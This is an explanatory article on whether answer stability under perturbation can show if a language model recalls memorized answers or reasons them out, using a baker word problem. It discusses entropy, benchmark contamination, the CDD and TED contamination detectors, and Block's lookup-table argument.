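# Answer stability under perturbation as evidence of recall versus reasoning in language models

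## What are recall, reasoning and answer stability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns it learned from a very large body of existing text. When a model answers a question correctly, it may be reproducing an answer that appeared with the question in its training text, which researchers call recall or memorization. It may instead be working the answer out from what the question says, which they call reasoning. Researchers often cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

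Answer stability, one possible source of evidence, is how far a model's answer stays the same when someone repeats the question or asks an altered version of it. A perturbation is a controlled change to the question, its conditions or the model's written reasoning. A stable answer doesn't by itself show understanding, because a recited answer comes out the same every time, just as a sound calculation does.

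A grade-school arithmetic problem illustrates the distinctions. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left? The answer is 6 × 12 − 50 = 22.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

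*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the decoder's choice of token to throwing a dart at a line of length one. Each token has a segment as long as its probability, and the decoder picks the token whose segment the dart hits. Suppose a model has written "The number of rolls left is" and the next token is 22 with probability 0.97, 32 with probability 0.02 or 72 with probability 0.01. Nearly every dart lands on 22. A different model might give the same three numbers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

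Output entropy puts a figure on how spread out such a distribution is. With natural logarithms, the formula is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

For probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the three terms are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, so H is about 0.15. For 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they are 0.367, 0.361 and 0.361, so H is about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. If someone asks the question ten times and each answer is an independent draw, all ten answers will be 22 about 74% of the time with the first distribution and about 0.01% of the time with the second.

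Entropy measures only the spread of the probabilities. A model that put 0.97 on 32 and 0.02 on 22 would have the same entropy of 0.15 and would nearly always be wrong. Aboulalaâ traces this to training, which fits a model to text using an objective with no term that refers to the world. A high probability therefore means that a continuation is typical, whether or not it is true.

The spread also depends on a setting called temperature. Before applying softmax, the decoder divides every raw score by the temperature T. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives the tokens' probabilities, with the entropy of each row added.

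| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

The model is identical in all three rows. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the most likely token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding. Even the 0.4/0.3/0.3 model then writes 22 every time, so a claim that a model "always gives the same answer" means little unless we know the temperature.

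Real services do not always return the same output for the same prompt, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give slightly different scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ.

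### Answer recall, procedure recall and reasoning

Answer recall means producing an answer or solution text stored from training, without working it out from the question. For example, the training data may have included a homework-help page with the baker problem and its answer, 22. A model that recalls 22 from that page uses the numbers 6, 12 and 50 only to recognize the problem.

Procedure recall means applying a stored solution method because the question looks familiar, without checking that the method fits. The training text surely contained many problems in which somebody fills containers and sells some of the contents, though it may never have contained the baker problem itself. The usual solution to such problems is to multiply and subtract. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) describes the same behavior in harder mathematics, where models memorize techniques and apply them without judging whether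 they still suit a modified problem.

Reasoning means computing an answer from the content of the question, so that the answer changes when the relevant content changes. It can use familiar steps. A model that reasons about the baker will also multiply and subtract, but unlike in procedure recall, its method depends on what happened to the rolls in the question. Reasoning can also be incorrect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, use the term noisy reasoning for a process that follows the right steps but has some chance of error at each one, so that longer problems go wrong more often.

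Recall and reasoning lie on a continuum. A stored method may apply only to problems about bakers, to any problem about removing things from groups, or even more broadly, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes reasoning. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) likewise describe models as having abstract skill "to an extent" as well as narrow procedures.

A model can also combine recall and reasoning in one answer. For example, it may recall that 6 × 12 = 72, as most adults do, and then compute 72 − 50. For this reason, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores memorization separately for each token of a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. One token may depend mainly on a common phrase just before it, and another on words in the question that often appeared with it in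 the training text.

### What counts as memorized

Research on memorization began largely with concerns about privacy and copyright, and its definitions deal more with stored text than with answers to questions. The most widely used definition is verbatim extractability. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given a k-token passage that precedes the string in the training data, produces the string under greedy decoding. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with exactly those digits, the number is extractable.

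Greedy decoding makes this a yes-or-no test, which misses text that a model would produce often but not as its most likely continuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore reports the probability of generating the exact target. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) also illustrates, with the digits of pi, that a model may continue a memorized sequence much further after one prompt than after another, so a failed extraction does not prove that the model hasn't memorized the text.

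Conversely, a model's output can match training text that the model didn't memorize. Any competent model will continue "one, two, three" with "four", whether or not it memorized a particular page containing those words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count a sequence as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than would be expected from a comparison with similar text it never saw in training. To count as *extractably* memorized, the sequence must also be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

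Their warning about short sequences applies especially to the baker problem. The stored answer, "22", is only a token or two long, and a model that had never seen the problem but could do arithmetic would predict it just as confidently. A match on the final answer is therefore very poor evidence of recall, while a word-for-word match on a long and idiosyncratic solution would be much better evidence.

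Counterfactual memorization asks a causal question instead: how much difference did one training example make? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for an example x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance is the share of the example's tokens that a model predicts correctly. If models trained with a page predict 90% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 40%, the page scores 0.5. The definition is meant to exclude common text. If the baker's solution appears on a thousand websites, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so that copy scores near zero even though the model may be able to recite the solution perfectly. An evaluator worried about recitation would care about this case, which the verbatim extractability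 definition captures.

We can't tell from either definition how a model produced a given answer, because a model that has stored the solution to the baker problem can still do the arithmetic when asked.

### Three kinds of stability

The simplest kind is stability across repeated samples, where a model is asked the same question several times in the same words. Measuring it means deciding which answers count as the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each string counts separately, but 0.33 if the first two, which mean the same thing, are merged into one answer with probability 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues call this second quantity semantic entropy. They estimate it by sampling several answers, grouping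 those that imply one another, and computing the entropy over the groups.

When a model writes out its steps, the entropy of its wording can be much higher than the entropy of its final answer. One solution to the baker problem multiplies 6 by 12 and subtracts 50. Another empties four trays and takes 2 rolls from the fifth to account for the 50 rolls, which leaves 10 + 12. A model that alternates between these solutions varies its wording but always answers 22. Answers that agree in meaning can still be false. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them.

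Stability across answer-preserving edits means that a model gives the same answer when a question is changed in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as by paraphrasing it. *DS-1000* (2022), a collection of programming problems, calls a change from "Create a 5x5 matrix" to "I need a matrix sized 5x5" a surface perturbation. A model should be stable under such edits, and if its answer changes, it has responded to something irrelevant.

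When an edit changes the correct answer, the model's answer should change too. If a question that asked for the maximum now asks for the minimum, a model that keeps its old answer has made an error, and *DS-1000* treats a return of the original answer as a sign of memorization. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) requires that an edited puzzle look very similar to the original, be solvable by the same principle at about the same difficulty, and have a single solution that differs from the old one. Keeping the difficulty similar matters because a wrong answer might otherwise only mean that the new puzzle was harder.

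Applied to the baker, idealized versions of the three processes give these answers:

| Version of the problem | Answer recall | Procedure recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: sells 50 rolls | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Reworded: "six trays of a dozen rolls, 50 sold" | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| New number: sells 40 rolls | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| New situation: buys in 40 more rolls | 22 | 32 | 112 |

Real models fit the table less neatly, because a paraphrase may fail to trigger a stored answer and an arithmetic slip can lead to a wrong answer despite good reasoning. The last row deliberately breaks the rule that the same principle should solve both versions, because a test can detect that a model is merely repeating a method only when the method stops working.

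### Benchmarks and contamination

Evaluators mostly measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring. A benchmark question about how many rolls a baker has left represents the many similar questions that users might ask. The score is useful only to the extent that success on the benchmark carries over to those questions.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, weakens that link. It happens easily because popular benchmarks are public and people quote, copy and discuss them online. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit contamination, where the test item appears in its original form, from implicit contamination, where a variant appears, such as a translation or a version with added explanation or a different solution. A search for exact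 copies would miss a page about a florist with 6 buckets of 12 tulips who sells 50, though for a model it is nearly the same problem. A training text like this, equivalent in content to a test question but worded differently, is called a semantic duplicate.

Recalling leaked answers can inflate a model's benchmark score. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the problems of some type, and 300 of the 1,000 such problems in a benchmark leaked into its training data. If the model recites all 300 answers correctly and solves 60% of the other 700 problems, it scores 72%. It would score 60% on fresh problems, but the difference can't be detected from the benchmark result alone. Inflation from procedure recall is harder to detect, because a recalled procedure also works on fresh problems that follow the familiar pattern.

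However, the presence of a problem in the training data does not show that a model recalled the answer, because the model may still have calculated it. The same uncertainty affects alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that refuses a well-known dangerous request may be responding to the request's content or repeating a stored response to a familiar sentence.

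## Why can a stable answer come from either recall or reasoning?

Recall and reasoning both give 22 in the baker problem, and both usually give 22 again after a rewording, so a repeated 22 is weak evidence of which process the model used. An observation is evidence of recall only if it is more likely when a model recalls than when it reasons, and the ratio of those two likelihoods determines how strong the evidence is. To distinguish the two processes, an evaluator needs a test on which they would usually produce different outputs.

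### Combinations of edit and output

Editing a question may change the correct answer, the model's output, both, or neither. The table covers cases where the model answered the original baker problem correctly.

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit preserves the correct answer (reworded, still 22) | Expected from reasoning, and from recall if the model still recognizes the question. Almost no evidence either way. | The wording mattered when it shouldn't have. The new wording may have failed to trigger a stored answer, or the model may have slipped or guessed. Weak evidence against sound reasoning. |
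| Edit changes the correct answer (sells 40 rolls, now 32) | The edit had no effect on the answer. Strong evidence of answer recall. | Evidence against answer recall. An output of 32 fits both reasoning and procedure recall. Any other new number is an error of unknown origin. |

The bottom-left cell is the most informative, but only if the edit changes the correct answer. Suppose an evaluator changes the baker's trays from 6 to 7 and the rolls sold from 50 to 62. The correct answer is still 7 × 12 − 62 = 22, so a model that calculates correctly would look as if it were reciting.

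*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used this pairing of tests before today's chatbots existed. It introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software using only its inputs and outputs. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet being classified as positive or negative. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known expected effect. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline, the program should not rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

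Both test types derive from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks the relationship between two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right label for either tweet. But a program that called every tweet negative would pass all the invariance tests, and it would pass the airline test too, because its rating never rises. To catch it, a tester has to require a specific new output. CheckList includes such tests. In a task about whether two questions are duplicates, the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, and the correct label becomes "not duplicate". Changing the baker's numbers is a test of this stricter type.

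Ribeiro and colleagues could treat the model as a black box because they wanted to find bugs. Anyone who uses the same tests to distinguish recall from reasoning must make assumptions about how each process would behave.

### A worked example with assumed probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much those assumptions matter. All probabilities in this example are illustrative. Before the test, we give recall and reasoning a 50% chance each. For now, "recall" means answer recall.

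| Observation | Probability if recalling | Probability if reasoning | Chance of recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, same answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Paraphrase, different answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| New numbers, old answer | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% |
| New numbers, any other answer | 0.6 | 0.98 | 38% |

The 0.8 allows for paraphrases that fail to trigger the stored answer, and the 0.9 for slips in reasoning. The 0.4 is well below 1 because a model with a stored answer may still notice the new number and calculate. The 0.02 covers miscalculations that happen to land on the old answer. The first and third results are then

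(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 = 47%

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.20 / 0.21 = 95%

An unchanged answer after a paraphrase barely shifts the probability of recall from 50%, but if the model gives the old answer after the numbers change, recall is almost certain. If it gives a different answer after the numbers change, the probability of recall only falls to 38%, because we assumed that a model relying on recall would give the old answer less than half the time.

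More paraphrases help less than one might expect because they are hardly independent tests. A stored answer that one rewording triggers will probably come up after the next rewording too. If the answer survived ten paraphrases that were fully independent, the chance of recall would fall to 24%, but in the extreme case where all ten count as a single test, it stays at 47%.

Now suppose the training data contained many rewordings of the question. A recalling model might then keep its answer after 98% of paraphrases, and an unchanged answer would put the chance of recall at 52%. The paraphrase test would be useless, or very slightly misleading to anyone who treats a pass as a sign of reasoning. The number test would still give 95%, provided the rewordings all kept the original numbers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*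 that training on semantic duplicates can also raise scores on questions the model never saw.

The number test can't distinguish procedure recall from reasoning either, since procedure recall also gives 32 when the baker sells 40 rolls. If we start with even odds and both have a 0.02 chance of returning 22, the odds stay even whether or not the model returns 22. Separating them takes an edit that breaks the stored method, like the harder ones in *MATH-Perturb* or the version in which the baker buys 40 more rolls. Suppose that, in that version, a model with a stored procedure has a 0.6 chance of subtracting anyway and answering 32, and a reasoning model has a 0.05 chance of giving that answer. With the same even starting odds, an answer of 32 makes procedure recall 92% likely.

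*GeoLaux* (2025), a collection of geometry problems for models that can read images, includes a test that changes the numbers in 159 problems. Accuracy did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the old answers. These results are strong evidence against answer recall. *GeoLaux* presents them as strong evidence of genuine reasoning, but the edits left every geometric relationship and every question unchanged, so a stored method would have worked equally well on both versions.

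### How realistic are the assumptions?

The 0.9 for reasoning under paraphrase is too high for some models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly across paraphrases, but individual questions often switched between right and wrong, and the highest mismatch rate was above 23%. If reasoning kept its answer only 80% of the time, the same as recall, the paraphrase test could not help distinguish the two.

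*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence relevant to the 0.02. It reversed existing problems by hiding one number in each, giving the original answer as a known fact, and asking for the hidden number. The baker problem would become "A baker fills some trays with 12 rolls each, sells 50 rolls and has 22 left. How many trays were there?" Across 20 models, the rate of giving the *original* answer to naturally worded reversals ranged from 0.2% on a 2026 benchmark to 2.9% on a 2021 one. The rate reached 5.7% with a cruder version of the reversals, but those prompts often still contained the original question, which a model might have answered instead.

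The higher rates on older benchmarks are consistent with models having seen those problems more often in training. Zhao and colleagues call their memorization analysis suggestive rather than conclusive because they had no access to the training data. A model can also copy 22 from the prompt without having memorized anything, because the reversed question contains the old answer.

Such low return rates are evidence that recall is rare only if stored answers tend to survive the edit. With the assumed 0.4 and 0.02, a return rate of 2.9% would mean that models recalled about 2% of the answers and reasoned out the rest. But the 0.4 is a guess, because checking it would require questions that we already knew the model answered by recall. If recall led back to the old answer only 4% of the time instead of 40%, the same 2.9% would mean that models recalled about 45% of the answers.

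Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried both kinds of edit on the same grade-school problems. They kept only problems that a model could already answer before writing any reasoning, since these are especially hard to classify as recall or calculation. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave these results in English:

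| | No written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after a paraphrase | 81% | 99% |
| Old answer after one number changed | 32% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized some answers but largely recomputed them. The bottom row probably overstates the memorization. About 10% of the edited questions still had the same correct answer, so returning it was right, and Liu and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound. The figures are also pass@10 scores, which count a question if any of ten attempts matches the old answer. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of matching by accident, at least one of the ten would match 18% of the time. Those two effects could account for the whole 20%. Returning the old answer is much stronger evidence of memorization when a model gets one attempt, or when the evaluator counts how many of the ten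 attempts return it.

### Training a model to be consistent

If stability were a sign of reasoning, teaching a model to treat equivalent problems alike should make it reason better. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, a study led from the University of Pennsylvania. They used problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), along with variants that have different numbers but need the same calculation. The GSM8K set had 1,121 originals and 6,701 variants. In the main experiments, the models wrote a short program to calculate each answer, a technique called program-of-thought, so that arithmetic slips would not hide errors in the method.

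Their central measure, all-variants accuracy, is an average over the variants despite its name, so a model gets credit for each variant it solves even if it fails the others. The gap is the accuracy on the original problems minus this average. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote a chain of thought instead of a program, it solved 97.3% of the GSM8K originals and 72.6% of the variants. Part of this gap is an artifact, because roughly 8% of the GSM8K variants, and 17% of those for MATH, had wrong answer keys. Zhou and colleagues report that removing these variants changed the gaps only modestly.

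They then gave two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, further training on GSM8K problems paired with correct programs. In the "concrete" regime, the problems kept their names and numbers. In the "masked" regime, labeled variables such as *alice_books* replaced them, leaving the structure of the problem without its particular values. For Llama on GSM8K, the results were:

| | Before | Concrete | Masked |
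|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| All-variants accuracy | 69.2% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.4 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Problems with the original right but some variant wrong | 431 | 213 | 212 |
| Problems with the original and every variant wrong | 20 | 48 | 48 |

Accuracy rose by about five points on both originals and variants, so the gap between them hardly changed. Llama became far more consistent, and the number of problems it solved in the original form but failed in some variant fell by half. But Zhou and colleagues write that the models "learn to fail the same way". The number of problems Llama failed in every version more than doubled, and Mistral's rose from 158 to just over 200.

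They inspected 20 of the consistent failures by hand. In some, the model repeated a single mistake in every version, and in others it alternated among a few. Rounding was a common weakness. For example, a baker who puts 12 rolls on each tray needs 5 trays for 50 rolls, but 50 / 12 is about 4.17. A program that only divides will be wrong for every order that leaves a remainder, whatever the numbers are. When the researchers rounded the results automatically, the trained Llama's accuracy on variants rose from about 75% to 83%. Many of its errors therefore came from one missing step in an otherwise suitable calculation, which is a milder failure than "consistency without correctness" might suggest.

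The improvement in consistency largely disappeared when the trained models wrote chains of thought instead of programs, and it did not carry over to MATH. This looks more like a stored way of writing programs for one kind of problem than a better understanding of the problems. Paraphrase tests can also show consistency without correctness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that several models were highly consistent across rewordings, but often with low accuracy.

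### Could a lookup table pass every test?

All these tests infer an inner process from behavior, but Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavior alone can never establish what that process is. He imagines a machine that converses by typing. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each further reply from the user, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

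The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of that person's skill at chess. Perturbation tests would not expose the machine either. Its list contains the baker who sells 50 rolls, the baker who sells 40, the baker who buys 40 and every rewording of each, so its output would change exactly when it should.

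Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) brings it into the debate about whether language models are intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

A more practical reply is that the machine would be too large to build. Block himself roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences per hour, that makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. That is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but it matters much less to an evaluator who wants to know what process is likely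 in an actual model.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Speech at 200 words per minute, with about 5 bits of information per word, carries 16.7 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations to store, so a machine with N bits of storage lasts about

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

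If the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in the smallest physically meaningful volume, it would last about 37 seconds. A radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and more realistic storage would last less than 6 seconds.

A lookup table for test questions grows in the same way. If each of the three numbers in the baker problem can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are a billion versions. With a hundred wordings of each, the table needs 100 billion entries for a single problem, while one line of arithmetic solves them all. A model that correctly answers a large random sample of these versions is therefore very unlikely to be looking up each answer. The sample has to be new as well as random, because a table of only the published versions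 would pass a test built from them.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the limits of stored answers with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. It also cites an experiment with a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers withheld a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data, then tested the model on games from the full tree. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which would be very hard to explain if it could only repeat stored sequences.

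Retrieval can also be approximate. Yetman considers the objection that language models sort each new input into a group of similar ones and return whatever suits that group. A translator that groups words by pairs of letters could match "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it correctly into French without having seen it before. Yetman replies that such groups would themselves be learned representations of the input, so a model that used them would not be a plain lookup table. Approximate retrieval remains a serious possibility for an evaluator, because it resembles procedure recall. A model could have a single group for all problems in which somebody fills containers and then removes some of the contents, and apply "multiply, then subtract" to all of them. That model would solve nearly all 100 billion versions of the baker problem but would still answer 32 when the baker buys 40 rolls.

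## Does a low-entropy answer show that it was memorized?

Sampling the same question fifty times is easier than writing fifty careful edits of it. If a model varies its wording more when it works out an answer than when it recites one, repeated wording across samples would be a convenient sign of recall.

### How CDD measures repetition

Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), a method from Dong and colleagues, turns repetition into a test for contamination. It needs only the text of a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities and training data are secret. For each benchmark question, the evaluator:

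1. generates one answer at temperature zero, the greedy output;
2. samples 50 more answers at temperature 0.8;
3. measures each sample's edit distance from the greedy output, meaning the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other;
4. calculates the peakedness, which is the share of samples that are nearly identical to the greedy output;
5. flags the question as contaminated if the peakedness is above 0.01.

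As a formula,

peakedness = (number of samples with edit distance ≤ 0.05 × L) / 50

where L is the length of the longest sample in tokens, capped at 100. For long solutions, "nearly identical" therefore means within five edits. With 50 samples, the smallest peakedness above zero is 1/50, or 0.02, so a single near-match is enough to flag a question.

CDD compares the wording of sampled solutions with that of the greedy output, not their final answers. If the greedy output is a 100-token solution to the baker problem, a sample that differs only by ending with 32 instead of 22 counts toward the peakedness, even though it is wrong. A correct sample that reaches 22 by emptying four trays and taking 2 rolls from the fifth does not count. CDD uses the greedy output in place of the leaked text because the training data may have contained only a variant of the official solution.

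To test CDD, Dong and colleagues trained four models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on leaked benchmark questions, with up to 20 passes over the data. They trained two on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and two on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Across 2,224 test cases, CDD correctly classified 71.5% of programming cases and 70.6% of math cases as contaminated or clean. Its AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks true cases above false ones (50% is chance and 100% is perfect), was 76% for programming and 85% for math. On an average of accuracy, AUROC and a third measure called F1, CDD's relative gain over the best competing method was 30.2% for programming and 21.8% for math. However, the competing methods were weak, and none had an AUROC above about 57% on programming.

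A companion method, Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution (TED), is meant to correct a contaminated model's score. It discards every sample within two edits of the greedy output, removes exact duplicates and scores the rest. In one experiment, a clean model solved 21.9% of problems per attempt. After 20 passes over the leaked data, it solved 93.0%, which TED reduced to 30.8%.

TED works only if the repeated answers are memorized. Suppose a model solves the baker problem in nearly the same words 45 times out of 50 and makes a mistake in the other five. TED would discard the 45 correct solutions and give the model zero. TED lowered the clean model's score by only one percentage point, but that model failed most of the problems and so had few confident, correct answers for TED to discard.

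### How often would a confident model repeat itself?

Dong and colleagues justify CDD with a short calculation. If a model's output tokens have an average probability of 0.95, they estimate, two samples will share the same 100 tokens with a probability of only about 0.005, so a model that keeps producing identical text has most likely memorized it. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the chance that a new sample reproduces a given 100-token output is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. That result is extremely sensitive to the 0.95, and also to the length:

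| Probability of each token | 20-token output recurs | 100-token output recurs | 300-token output recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.998 | 96% | 82% | 55% |

A model that gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.998 will produce that solution word for word 82% of the time, whether or not it saw the solution in training.

The low threshold makes false alarms likely even at a per-token probability of 0.95. Over 50 samples, the chance of at least one exact repeat is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)⁵⁰, or 26%, and one repeat would be enough to flag a clean question. Near-matches are more common. If each of 100 tokens independently had a 5% chance of differing from the greedy output, a sample would be within five edits of that output 62% of the time. The true figure is lower because a changed word usually affects the words after it.

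When Dong and colleagues compared samples from a clean version of CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, only about 0.35% of the pairs matched exactly. That rate rose more than twentyfold after the model was trained on the leaked problems just once. Treating repeated answers as a sign of memorization was therefore reasonable for models of this kind, but it is much less safe for a model that can solve the problems easily.

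*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that most tokens in a chain of thought have low entropy, while a minority of "forking tokens", where the text could continue in several ways, have high entropy. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds that the low-entropy tokens are typically word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. A model's near-certainty about 72 after "6 × 12 =" is as weak a sign of recall as a match on a short final answer.

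Repetition therefore depends largely on the number of forks. If a 100-token solution has 95 tokens with probability 0.999 and five forks with probability 0.5, it recurs 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 2.8% of the time. With only one fork, it recurs 45% of the time. A routine problem with one obvious way to write the solution has few forks. However, *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus among researchers on whether high-entropy tokens mark real choices between lines of reasoning or just uncertainty.

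Training unrelated to the test questions can also lower entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next token. Alignment tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the number of likely openings would drop from 62 billion to about six. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, can also lower entropy while hiding the usual signs of contamination.

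This makes the results for ChatGPT hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues tested two 2023 versions of the model with a stricter form of CDD, which required exact matches in more than 20% of samples. It flagged 24% of HumanEval problems for the June version and 41% for the November version, an increase they attribute to growing contamination. But the November version also solved more problems (72% against 61%), and a better or more heavily tuned model could become more repetitive without seeing any test questions.

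Two comparisons partly support their interpretation. When they changed the function headers and example tests in HumanEval and translated the instructions into German, French and Chinese, CDD flagged only 11% of the problems for the November version. This would be expected if the familiar wording had triggered stored solutions, although a model may also be less certain in another language. CDD flagged none of 90 newer programming problems, but the model solved only 8% of those, so it could have been both confident and correct on only a few.

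### Contamination without repetition

CDD can also miss contamination. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested it on three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K, Sela trained them on 300 ordinary problems plus 100 leaked ones, then checked whether CDD could distinguish the leaked problems from 100 that the models had not seen. Some training runs updated all of a model's parameters, while others used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged.

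The table shows detection accuracy for the largest model after three passes over the data. Chance is 50%. Perplexity and Min-k% Prob both use the probabilities a model gives to the test text itself.

| What Sela trained | Copies of each leaked problem | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small add-on (0.19% of model size) | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Small add-on | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
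| Large add-on (5.9% of model size) | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| Large add-on | 5 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Large add-on | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All parameters | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All parameters | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Across GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, CDD exceeded 55% accuracy in only 7 of 27 such conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k% Prob. Sela used whichever threshold gave CDD the best results, so the default of 0.01 does not explain its poor performance. Changing the temperature, the number of samples or the permitted edit distance did not fix the problem either.

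In one leaked problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, so she ends up with 29. The model with the small add-on was trained on ten copies of this problem, but its greedy output gave 42 and a sample gave 38. The fully trained model reproduced the official solution word for word both times. Sela concludes that CDD works only when training narrows the model's outputs to the memorized text.

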